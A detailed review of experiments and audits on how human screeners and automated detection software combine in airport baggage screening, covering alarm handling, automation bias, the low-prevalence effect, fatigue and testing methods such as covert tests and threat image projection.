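The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues tested whether airports could let passengers leave electronics in their bags. The analysis covered 98 screeners from one international airport. They had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images, 48 of which contained a gun, a knife or a bomb in an electronic device. The simulated explosives detection system (EDS) alarmed on 12 of the 16 bombs and gave 34 false alarms.

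One group of screeners saw the electronics in separate trays without the EDS, a second saw them in trays with the EDS, and a third saw them inside bags with the EDS. The second group upheld 58% of the real alarms and 13% of the false ones, and caught 40% of the bombs the EDS had missed. The third group upheld 46% of the real alarms and 8% of the false ones, and caught 18% of the missed bombs.

The first row below estimates the joint performance in the experiment from these shares. The other rows estimate what the same screeners and EDS would have achieved in other arrangements if the screeners had behaved the same way. The hit rates are for bombs only.

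| Arrangement | Electronics in trays: hits / false alarms | Electronics in bags: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image and may clear alarms (as tested) | 54% / 9% | 39% / 3% |
| Screener views only alarmed images and may clear them | 44% / 1% | 35% / 1% |
| Every alarm goes to a search, nobody views cleared images | 75% / 9% | 75% / 9% |
| Every alarm goes to a search, a screener views cleared images | 85% / 17% | 80% / 12% |

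The screeners who could overrule the EDS missed far more bombs than it would have missed alone. With trays, they also did not reduce the number of searches. They cleared most of the false alarms but stopped about as many harmless bags that the EDS had passed. Comparing searches is slightly unfair to the screeners, because they were also looking for guns and knives, which an EDS does not detect, and this presumably led to some of the extra stops.

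Screeners who had the EDS still found more bombs in trays than screeners without it, although they also stopped nearly twice as many harmless bags. An airport that compared detection before and after installing the EDS would therefore see an improvement, and might never notice that the EDS alone would have detected even more.

The researchers recommended the arrangement in the last row of the table, in which every alarmed bag gets a further check and screeners still inspect the images. It has the highest hit rates but also stops the most harmless bags. The hit rate of alarm-only viewing depends on whether screeners may clear the explosives alarms they see. If they may, it has the lowest hit rate of the four arrangements. If every explosives alarm leads to a search, its hit rate for bombs is the same as the machine's alone.

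### When people found what the machine missed

Screeners did much better in a later experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). In it, 99 screeners used a simulated EDS with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Each screener judged 534 images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The screeners were split into three groups that differed only in where the false alarms fell: on harmless bags, on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, or on a mixture of the two.

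In the three groups, screeners and the machine together detected 93%, 92% and 90% of the bombs, with a false alarm rate no higher than the machine's alone. Even if screeners had upheld every real alarm, they would still have had to find at least 60% of the bombs the machine missed to reach these rates. In this experiment, having screeners view every image raised detection clearly above the machine's level.

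Several differences from the 2022 experiment help explain this. The bombs were of a kind that trained screeners usually recognise. Screeners also had much more reason to believe the alarms, since 48 of the 80 were real, compared with 12 of 46 in 2022. Finally, the researchers left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which probably made the results look somewhat better. No group worked without an EDS, so it is unclear how many of the bombs screeners would have found unaided.

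When some of the machine's boxes marked the wrong part of a bag containing a weapon, screeners missed the harder type of weapon more often, by about eight percentage points. If every alarm had led to a search, an officer would have opened these bags and might have found the weapon.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, used simulated subway baggage to study how people's contribution changes as software improves. The study recruited 21 graduate students and analyzed data from 18. Three groups of six worked with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The software's hit rate equaled its accuracy in each group, and its false alarm rates were 30%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

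Each student judged 100 images with each of three kinds of alarm, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item. A binary alarm said either "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added two messages for less certain judgements. With the third kind, which Zhou calls automated decision, the software hid the images it had cleared and the student checked the rest. This is image on alarm only, which differs from the automated decision tested by Hättenschwiler and colleagues.

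| Software is right | d′ of the software alone | d′ with a student and a binary alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 1.05 | about 1.8 |
| 80% of the time | 1.68 | about 2.4 |
| 90% of the time | 2.56 | about 2.8 |

The students improved on the software at every level, but the improvement shrank as the software got better. Zhou estimates that the students would have reached a d′ of about 2 unaided, though the study did not test this. Graded alarms worked reasonably well with the two weaker versions of the software. With the best version, they lowered the joint d′ to 1.87, well below the software's own. Zhou suggests that when the software is nearly always right, the extra messages add little and give people more chances to make mistakes.

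These results need more caution than those from professional screeners because the groups were very small and Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the software. That exclusion removes the kind of result that would count against human review. The study also doesn't report separate hit and false alarm rates for the students. In his thesis, Sterchi found that d′ is not the best measure of screeners' ability, because it can change when they merely become more or less willing to stop bags.

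Zhou reports no detection results for alarm-only viewing, arguing that d′ cannot be compared when images are hidden. The study's support for this arrangement with highly reliable software therefore rests largely on the students' trust in it. They rated it highest at 90% reliability and had little faith in it at 70%, when they knew it would hide nine prohibited items in every 100 images.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) reports a less encouraging result with equally reliable software. Participants looked for knives in colour X-ray images, with and without an aid that gave its verdict in words and was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared participants' performance with several mathematical models of how people might combine the aid's judgement with their own.

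The least efficient model fit best. In it, a person follows the aid half of the time and otherwise ignores it. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 86.5% of the time with the aid, which is less often than if they had always followed it. Changing how common the knives were, or whether the aid's result appeared before or after the image, made little difference.

### Recorded decisions from an airport

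Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, used 33,819 real bag images from a major airport and the decisions more than 100 security inspectors had made about them. They ran detection software on the same images, and an expert judged which decisions were right. The researchers developed the software themselves, and most of them work at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security.

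They then combined the two sets of decisions in two ways. In one, inspectors reviewed only the software's alarms and could clear them. In the other, every alarm stopped the bag, and inspectors reviewed only the bags the software had cleared. The results below come from the paper's counts, with false alarms given as a share of harmless bags.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
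| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Inspectors review alarms | 86.3% | 1.9% |
| Inspectors review cleared bags | 100% | 22.6% |

Huang and colleagues give a hit rate of 96.1% for inspectors reviewing the software's alarms, the same as for the software alone. That figure can't be right, because it counts 840 prohibited items as stopped even though the inspectors cleared them after the software had flagged them. Without those items, the hit rate is 86.3%. Reviewing alarms stopped fewer prohibited items than either the software or the inspectors did alone, because a bag is stopped only when both agree.

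Even so, the inspectors improved detection beyond what a stricter alarm threshold would have achieved. On the d′ index, the software scored 2.6, the inspectors 3.0, and the two together 3.2 when inspectors reviewed the alarms. At the combination's false alarm rate, the software alone would have caught only about 70% of the prohibited items. Human review of alarms was a good way to reduce searches in a lane that cannot search a fifth of all harmless bags, although it missed more items than searching every bag that set off an alarm.

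The perfect hit rate in the last row is less certain, because the paper's classification has no category for prohibited items that both the software and the inspector missed. It counts a bag as harmless whenever both cleared it. If their errors had been independent, about 38 prohibited items should have got past both, and more if they tended to miss the same items. Either each caught everything the other missed, or the expert did not identify the items that got past both.

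These were also mostly everyday breaches of the rules. About a quarter of the bags contained a prohibited item, and power banks made up 82% of the items the inspectors flagged. The inspectors did find 339 items that the software had missed. Some were probably among the 144 flagged items in rare categories, which the software recognised less reliably. This is modest evidence for the argument that people notice things the software has no category for.

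The researchers combined decisions that inspectors had already made, so no inspector worked in either arrangement. An inspector who saw only alarms, or only bags the software had cleared, might have decided differently.

### What the studies agree on

A person adds most when they are better at the task than the machine. In the 2020 and 2025 experiments, trained screeners recognised the easier explosive targets and caught many that the machine missed. When the machine was better, as with the harder targets in 2020 and the hidden bombs in 2022, letting people overrule it lost more detections than it gained.

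A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern in other tasks. Across 106 experiments with people and AI systems, the combination performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Screening a bag is such a task, but an average across many fields does not establish what happens in any one of them.

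The comparison with the better of the two is also stricter than it sounds, because a combination can easily beat a person alone, as it did with electronics in trays, and still fall short of the machine. Defending a review requirement therefore means showing that adding a person improves on the machine alone.

A fixed rule can prevent the main loss, which occurs when screeners release a bomb that the machine has found. If every explosives alarm leads to a thorough search and screeners may only stop additional bags, the lane's hit rate cannot fall below the machine's, though the screeners may add little. The four Swiss studies from 2018 to 2025 all support this treatment of alarms, but the same small group of researchers ran them, so they are not fully independent.

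The Swiss organisation CASRA also advised that screeners keep viewing images for explosives as well as weapons, however alarms were handled, because an EDS misses some bombs that people can recognise. Supporters of full automation sometimes overlook this advice. Huegli and colleagues repeated it in 2025, and their results support it. These studies are good evidence against letting screeners dismiss explosives alarms, but not for leaving the images of cleared bags unviewed.

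### How far this applies to software approved in 2026

Most of the experiments simulated older machines that take flat X-ray views, with hit rates of 75% to 86% and false alarm rates of 7% to 20%. In 2021, CASRA expected CT-based systems to bring false alarms below 5%. A better machine leaves less for people to find, so their mistakes matter more by comparison. If a machine has a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and screeners behave as in the first example, checking cleared bags raises the hit rate only to 98.2% and more than doubles the false alarm rate, to 4.9%. If the screeners view every bag and may also clear alarms, they must uphold 98.8% of the correct alarms to match the machine's hit rate.

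People might trust a better machine more. In the 2020 experiment, screeners upheld a larger share of alarms when more of the alarms were real. They might also judge alarms better on a CT scanner, where they can turn the image. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) suggested in a small conference paper, *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, that a set procedure for resolving alarms on screen could further improve detection with three-dimensional images. These measures are possible alternatives to a ban on clearing alarms, though more evidence supports the ban.

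The kind of alarm matters as much as the age of the machine. The Swiss experiments tested alarms on explosive material, but screeners in a European alarm-only lane resolve only alarms on objects. Objects are easier to judge from an image, so screeners may well dismiss fewer correct alarms. The closest studies, by Boskemper and colleagues, Zhou, and Huang and colleagues, did not test screeners working with the software that European authorities have approved.

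In June 2025, CASRA announced that it had done a more relevant experiment, tracking screeners' eye movements as they worked with and without APID software (CASRA, 2025). It wanted to know how much correct alarms improve detection, whether screeners do worse when the software misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less when they have the software. The announcement gave no results. The second and third questions matter for lanes where a screener still views every image, because that screener's value depends on searching properly when the software gives no alarm.

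Laboratory tests also provide little evidence about how well screeners detect new kinds of threat, since screeners in these tests mostly look for things they have learned to recognise. In an exception reported in Sterchi's thesis, screeners found more threats of a kind they had not seen before when they became more willing to stop bags, and those who were good at recognising everyday objects improved the most. An airport that keeps people at the screens to catch threats the software wasn't trained to detect might therefore choose them for that ability and tell them to stop any bag containing something they can't identify. It would then have to accept more searches of harmless bags.

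## Which errors human review adds

Some reviewer mistakes make screening worse than it would be with the machine alone, while others only waste the review. If a screener releases a bag after the machine has correctly alarmed on a bomb, the review has caused the miss. If a screener overlooks a bomb in a bag that the machine cleared, the bag would have gone through without the review too. If a screener wrongly stops a harmless bag, it is searched unnecessarily, whether the machine alarmed on it or cleared it.

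Screeners made several of these errors before automation, when they had only a plain X-ray image. They missed rare items, grew tired, stopped looking too soon and sent colleagues to the wrong part of a bag. Requiring human review brings these errors back because people must look at the images again. Two other errors, dismissing a true alarm and wrongly trusting a machine that has raised none, happen only when people work with a machine's output.

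### Clearing a true alarm after many false ones

People who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a term from Shlomo Breznitz's 1983 book on false alarms. It helps explain why screeners in the Swiss experiments released so many of the bombs that the simulated explosive detection system (EDS) had marked.

The screener has to weigh the box on the screen against the image. Past false alarms make little difference if the object in the box is recognisably a bomb, but if it looks like nothing in particular and almost every earlier box was around something harmless, the screener will probably clear it. Accordingly, screeners in the 2020 experiment upheld more alarms on the easier explosive targets than on the harder ones.

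CASRA points out that these screeners upheld about as many alarms as were real. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people do it in other tasks too. If 30% of alarms are real, for example, people act on 30% of them. These screeners did better than someone choosing that 30% at random, who would release 70% of the threats the machine had found.

The 2022 experiment with electronic devices suggests that screeners do worse on harder images mainly because they become less willing to stop a bag. When the devices were inside bags rather than in trays, screeners upheld fewer real alarms, but also fewer false ones. Their ability to tell real alarms from false ones, measured by the d′ index, was almost the same, at 1.33 for trays and 1.30 for bags. The d′ values are rough calculations from group averages, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. If this interpretation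 is right, though, an instruction might help more than image training, because it can change screeners' willingness at once.

Reducing false alarms helps only up to a point, because real bombs are so rare that nearly every alarm at a checkpoint would be false even with a much better machine. The surest way to prevent this error is to search every bag with an explosives alarm, as CASRA recommends, so that screeners no longer decide on screen whether to clear it.

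### Trusting a machine that has raised no alarm

Automation bias can also make screeners look less carefully at images in which the software has marked nothing. In the 2022 experiment, screeners missed most of the bombs that the EDS had not marked, including 60% of those in the easier trays. Huegli and colleagues concluded that the screeners relied too much on the EDS, but thought this was understandable because only four of the 338 images without an alarm contained a bomb.

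But a missed bomb is evidence of automation bias only if the screener would have found it without the EDS. Screeners without an EDS caught fewer bombs overall than those with one, so they must have missed nearly half or more. They also stopped about 5% of harmless trays, while screeners with the EDS stopped 9% of the harmless trays it had not marked. Carelessness about unmarked images should have produced fewer stops. Every group that viewed electronics inside bags had the EDS, so the experiment cannot show how many bombs it caused screeners to miss in those bags.

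*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) studied an aid that marked guns and knives, as APID software does. It analysed data from 30 certified screeners and 30 students, half of whom had the aid. Each person judged 265 greyscale images, half of them with a gun or a knife. Those with the aid could have it draw a frame around the suspect object, have it only warn that the bag contained one, or switch it off.

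| | d′ without the aid | d′ with the aid | Bags stopped after an alarm | Bags cleared when there was no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 76% | 96% |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 58% | 88% |

The aid made the students better at the task and hardly changed the screeners' ability, but the screeners' decisions matched the aid's more often than the students' did. The researchers suggest that screeners estimated its reliability better, since its alarms were right 75% of the time. A simpler explanation is that screeners recognise guns and knives, so their decisions would often match a reliable aid's even if they ignored it.

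The aid did make screeners more willing to stop a bag. The published averages imply that it raised their hit rate from about 76% to 84% and their false alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, but its table contradicts this. The study cannot show whether screeners are misled when the aid misses a target, because it never missed one. Screeners cleared 96% of the bags that raised no alarm, but none of those bags contained a target.

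Asking screeners how much they trust a machine reveals little about how much they rely on it. In the 2019 study, screeners and students rated the aid about equally trustworthy, and the screeners' ratings had no relation to how often they followed it. Huegli and colleagues also found no significant relation in 2022. To find out whether its staff rely too much on the software, an airport has to test them with images that the software gets wrong.

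*Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025) tested one possible remedy, teaching screeners how the software works. The 33 screeners received either basic or detailed information about APID software, then explained images in which it had been right or wrong. Those given detailed information knew more facts about the software but did not explain its results better or trust it more. Within that group, screeners who liked working with technology tended to trust the software more than those who didn't. The researchers suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions and letting screeners practise with it. The trial was small and its published summary reports no detection rates, so it does not show that explanations are useless to screeners at work.

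The eye-tracking experiment on APID software should be more informative, but CASRA was still analysing the data in mid-2026.

### Missing threats because they are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in images that loosely resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

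A screener may miss more threats because they have become less willing to call something a threat or less able to see one. The false alarm rate helps distinguish these causes. Suppose a screener stops 89% of threats and 11% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 2.5. If threats become rarer and these rates fall to 69% and 2%, d′ is still about 2.5, so only the screener's willingness has changed. If the hit rate falls to 69% but the false alarm rate stays at 11%, d′ drops to about 1.7, and the screener has become worse at telling threats from harmless objects.

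Most of the evidence points to willingness. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research. It explains the finding with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, and how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence.

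Wolfe and Michael Van Wert also tested the opposite case, with targets in 98% of simulated bags. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people raised more false alarms but did not answer "yes" any faster. This suggests that people do not miss rare targets simply because they get used to a frequent answer and give it too quickly.

People may also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A screener who never looks at a knife cannot recognise it, however willing they are to stop the bag. Ending the search early can therefore lower d′ even when the screener's knowledge of threats is unchanged, so the distinction between willingness and ability is useful but imperfect.

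The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither having two people search together nor forcing people to answer more slowly improved detection. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, but this also increased false alarms.

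In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported a test of this remedy on 125 newly trained American screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in every set except the fourth, where half did and the screeners also received feedback. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Their training had therefore not kept them from missing more threats when threats were rare. Everyone saw the sets in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

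Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a version that fits more easily into daily work. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and only one image in ten contained a T. Some students saw a burst of 50 extra images with feedback in the middle of the task, and others saw 50 extra images scattered throughout it. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extras, and false alarms remained rare. They also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide there was no T.

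In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the extra images helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Later experiments suggested that the extra images drew people's attention to similar shapes, and that they worked by making targets seem more common rather than through feedback. Threat image projection (TIP) similarly inserts stored threat images among ordinary bags. If the result also holds for luggage, TIP will help screeners find threats that resemble the stored images but do little for unfamiliar ones. That would weaken the argument that people should view every image to catch threats the software has no category for.

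Feedback can also strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. They were repeatedly told that "no" was correct. At a checkpoint, screeners often learn from a search that a stopped bag was harmless, but they almost never learn that a cleared bag was dangerous. This one-sided feedback probably pushes them towards clearing bags, and TIP helps balance it by alerting them when they miss a projected threat.

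Laboratory studies cannot make threats as rare as they are in real screening. Caruso and colleagues counted prevalence as low when 1% to 30% of images contained a target, and real bombs are far rarer than that. Threat image projection (TIP) and covert tests add enough fake threats to bring the share screeners see into this range, although screeners may learn to recognise the projected images.

When threats are rare, a human check of cleared bags is less useful, but it doesn't lower detection. In the earlier example, the machine caught 90% of threats and screeners caught 40% of those it missed, for a total of 94%. If rarity cut the screeners' share to 25%, the total would be 92.5%, still better than the machine alone. Screeners' reluctance to report rare threats does lower detection when they may clear alarms, because it causes them to release threats that the machine had already found.

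### Getting tired at the screen

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth described an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. His work is the classic evidence that attention declines during long periods of watching for rare events.

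A bag image, unlike Mackworth's momentary jumps, stays on the screen until the screener decides or runs out of time, so a brief lapse in attention need not cause a miss. Wolfe's group looked for a decline in performance over time in its search experiments and found no clear one, and results for working screeners are mixed. Faviero's statement that performance begins to fall after ten minutes is therefore plausible but not settled.

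The Swiss experiments cannot settle this question because they tested fairly rested screeners, who took a ten-minute break halfway through, in line with the European limit of 20 minutes of continuous viewing. An airport that gives the same breaks may avoid much of the decline, but it has to pay for more screeners than it has screens.

### Stopping the search too soon

A screener who spots a forgotten water bottle may stop looking and miss a knife in the same bag. Screeners made this error long before they had software to help them. Radiologists, who are more likely to overlook a second abnormality after finding one, call it "satisfaction of search."

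Time pressure makes people more likely to miss a second target in the same image. innovations-report's *Contraband could hide in plain sight* describes an experiment by Mathias Fleck, Ehsan Samei and Stephen Mitroff in which some images contained two targets. People who worked at a speed based on their own practice session found the second target as reliably as the first. Those who had to keep up with a fast pace set by the researchers missed it more often. Mitroff suggested trying a remote search, in which screeners cannot see how many passengers are waiting. Remote viewing rooms already hide the queue from screeners, but this helps only if supervisors don't pressure them in other ways.

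A box the software draws can have a similar effect even when it marks something harmless. The screener checks the marked object, decides the alarm is false and clears the bag without properly searching the rest of the image. This may be why screeners in the 2025 experiment missed more knives when some boxes marked the wrong part of the image. The effect on guns was less clear. Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect at real checkpoints, where threats are rarer.

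That experiment also suggests that screeners can adapt if the machine's errors are predictable. For one group, every false alarm was on a bag with a gun or a knife elsewhere in it. This group upheld fewer false alarms than the others, possibly because its members had learned to keep looking when a box was wrong. Screeners at a checkpoint can't learn this, because nearly all false alarms there are on bags with no threat.

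An eye-tracking study of a very different task supports this explanation. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), people looked for faulty bars in images of chocolate moulds. When the software highlighted an intact area, they spent less time on the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, though responses varied a lot between people. Chocolate moulds are much tidier than luggage, so the size of the effect may not carry over to airport screening.

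Making the boxes less prominent might help screeners find targets outside them, but might also make targets inside them harder to find. Müller and colleagues cite research on X-ray images of tumours in which full circles, compared with broken circles or bars, helped people find targets inside the marked area but made them worse at finding targets outside it.

### Mistakes between the screen and the search table

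When a screener stops a bag, a colleague usually searches it. The colleague has to pick out the right bag, understand what worried the screener, and look in the right place. This is harder if the screener is in another room and cannot point to the spot. Published measurements of errors in this handover at airports are hard to find.

The 2019 study contains some indirect evidence that the aid led screeners to stop some dangerous bags for the wrong reason. Participants had to click on the suspicious object before they could stop a bag. Screeners with the aid stopped about 84% of the bags that contained a gun or a knife, but clicked on the right object in only 78%. Without the aid, the figures were about 76% and 74%. The stopping rates are estimates from the published averages.

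An officer who checked only the marked spot would miss the weapon in such a bag, but one who searched the whole bag could find it. The hit rate therefore depends on how researchers count these cases. Huegli and colleagues (2022) counted a success whenever the screener stopped a bag containing a threat, while Huegli and colleagues (2025) counted only threats that the screener had marked correctly.

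Airports can reduce handover errors by showing the marked image to the officer who searches the bag, automatically linking each image to its tray, and requiring a search of the whole bag. If bags that trigger an alarm go straight to a search, the screener is no longer involved, but the officer must still find the object that the software marked.

### What remains when software clears the easy bags

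With image on alarm only, screeners see only the bags that set off an alarm, so a missing alarm cannot mislead them. Threats that the software misses still get through, but the error is now the software's rather than the screener's, and nobody has a chance to correct it.

The images that remain are more likely to show a prohibited item. Suppose one bag in 500 contains a banned knife or tool, and APID software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. A screener who views every image would see such an item in one of every 500, while a screener who views only alarms would see one in about every 12. That should make screeners more willing to stop a bag for these items, and weaken both the low-prevalence effect and the cry-wolf effect. It would make almost no difference for bombs, which are so rare that most screeners would still never see a real one.

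The remaining images are also harder to judge, because the software has already cleared the bags that contain nothing like a threat. The harmless bags left are mostly those containing something that resembles a threat. A screener who scored well when most bags were easy may therefore score worse without having lost any skill.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers generally automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Those leftover tasks may be the hardest, and nobody has planned them as a sensible job for a person. Operators may also have to check a machine that the organisation installed because it outperformed them.

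Her argument fits some alarms better than others. The software may flag a harmless object as a knife when a person can easily see that it isn't one, so the decision left to the screener isn't especially hard. Her argument fits alarms on explosive material much better, because the screener must judge a material they can't identify by sight. In alarm-only lanes, European law keeps most of these decisions away from screeners by requiring another check for bags with an EDS alarm.

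| Error | Did it exist before automation? | What changes when screeners see only alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a true alarm | No | It remains possible wherever screeners may clear alarms on screen |
| Trusting a missing alarm | No | It disappears, but so does the chance to correct the machine's misses |
| Missing rare threats | Yes | It should weaken for common prohibited items, but hardly for bombs |
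| Getting tired | Yes | Screeners view fewer images, but may wait longer between them |
| Stopping the search too soon | Yes | Every image has a box that can draw attention away from the rest |
| Handover mistakes | Yes | They remain possible for every bag that a screener stops |

In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, Simpson, who runs training at Smiths Detection, describes the screener's new job as long periods of low engagement interrupted by difficult, important decisions. Simpson draws on current research trials with the University of Exeter and on lessons from other safety-critical sectors. Whether the description fits a particular airport depends largely on how the airport distributes the images. If a lane handles 200 trays an hour and 5% of them trigger alarms, a screener assigned only to that lane gets one image every six minutes. If ten lanes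 with the same traffic have alarms on 20% of trays and send their images to two screeners, each screener gets one every 18 seconds. Those two have little time to get bored, but they spend nearly all of it on doubtful images.

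## How the costs and benefits of review are measured and weighed

The value of a human check depends on how many more threats and harmless bags it stops, and on how much each matters. Airports and regulators can look for these numbers in laboratory certification, covert tests, threat image projection (TIP) and trials in working lanes. Each source covers a different part of the system and usually isn't designed to isolate what the human check contributes.

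### Certification, and what happens after installation

Certification tests give the clearest figures for a machine's accuracy, because laboratory testers can use real explosives and know what is in every bag. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), American detection standards specify the items a machine must find, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. For the standards GAO reviewed, TSA took two to seven years to install equipment in airports that met a new standard, so a newly installed scanner may meet a standard that is already several years old.

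Certification also shows only how a machine performed on the day of the test. Nextgov's *TSA Isn’t Doing Enough To Ensure Screening Tech Continues Working Over Time* (2019) reported the auditors' worry that performance can decline after installation. Screeners calibrate the equipment regularly, but this shows only that it is minimally operational. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security tested some explosive trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in use at airports and found that some no longer met the requirements. None of these were baggage scanners, so the result is a good reason to test CT scanners but not evidence that their performance has declined.

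Airport scanners are hard to test in place because, according to Passenger Terminal Today, it isn't feasible to run live explosives through them in an airport. TSA instead measures components, including the quality of the images a scanner produces. This can reveal a worn detector, but it only indirectly measures whether the software still finds explosives.

TSA adopted a policy of periodic reviews in 2020 and now plans one for each technology every two to three years. GAO still lists its recommendation to carry out these reviews as partially addressed. In February 2026, TSA said it had tested body scanners for image quality and had a plan for measuring deterioration in CT scanners. GAO was waiting for both sets of results.

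A human check could become more valuable if the machine's performance deteriorated. If the machine's hit rate fell from 90% to 80% and screeners still caught 40% of its misses, checking cleared bags would raise the overall hit rate by eight percentage points instead of four. But a poorer image would probably also make threats harder for screeners to spot, so the gain would be smaller.

### Covert tests

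In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to get a weapon or a mock explosive through the checkpoint. Covert testing is the only one of the four sources that routinely checks the whole system, including the search table, with a physical object.

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported the best-known result, that undercover investigators had succeeded in 95% of their attempts. Government officials confirmed to CNN that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to a CNN story carried by WTVR, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) covered the next round, but relied on a single unnamed source, who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

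The official summary of the 2017 tests, DHS OIG (2017), gives no rate but reports weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. DHS OIG (2022) reached the same conclusion about checked baggage, again without figures.

Outsiders can learn even less from the latest American tests. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, in November 2025 the inspector general issued a classified report on checkpoint tests. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. In March 2026 the recommendations were still unresolved, and the inspector general had received no evidence that TSA had acted on them.

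Allowing only for sampling error, 67 failures in 70 tests imply a true failure rate between about 88% and 99%. But the investigators set out to beat the system, so the result reflects its performance against skilled opponents who know its weak points, not against an average threat. The result also doesn't separate the machine's misses from the screener's, and anyone deciding whether to require human review needs that breakdown.

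Measured detection rates depend heavily on how difficult the test is. At the European airport discussed below, screeners passed 79% of nearly 1,200 covert tests of cabin baggage. According to the researchers' statistical model, an average screener at one checkpoint would detect about 82% of guns in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex ones. An airport could therefore raise its published score substantially by testing with easier bags.

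Who runs the tests also matters. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared the results of tests run by airport staff and by headquarters staff, about 12,000 from 2017 and 3,600 from early 2018. It concluded that the TSA office responsible could not ensure the quality of the results. Another TSA office had a sounder process, but none of the nine security weaknesses it had submitted for correction since 2015 had been formally resolved by September 2018.

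These findings are old. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor interviewed in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), cautions against judging today's checkpoints by them and wants more recent tests. His caution is fair, but the public has no newer figures.

### Threat image projection

TIP produces far more data than covert tests, because the system records a hit or a miss every time it projects a stored threat into a bag image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 such events from 728 screeners at one European airport, recorded during cabin baggage screening from July 2015 to June 2019.

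They first asked whether a screener's TIP score is reliable. In this sense, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from luck, such as who happened to get the easy images. The researchers split each screener's events into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed. Reliability rose with the number of events as a standard formula predicts:

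r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability with a given number of events and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many. In the first half-year, 93 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual screener, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the formula, reaching 0.9 takes about 3.9 times as many events, or roughly 360 per screener.

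By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 events, and reaching 0.9 required 728, more than any screener had seen. Average scores had risen, which left less difference between good and poor screeners. It is unclear from the data whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the projected images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

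The study also found that TIP scores predict how well screeners find real objects in covert tests. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing. For someone who would otherwise pass 79% of tests, that means passing about 85%. But screeners scored higher on TIP than in covert tests, so a TIP hit rate of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

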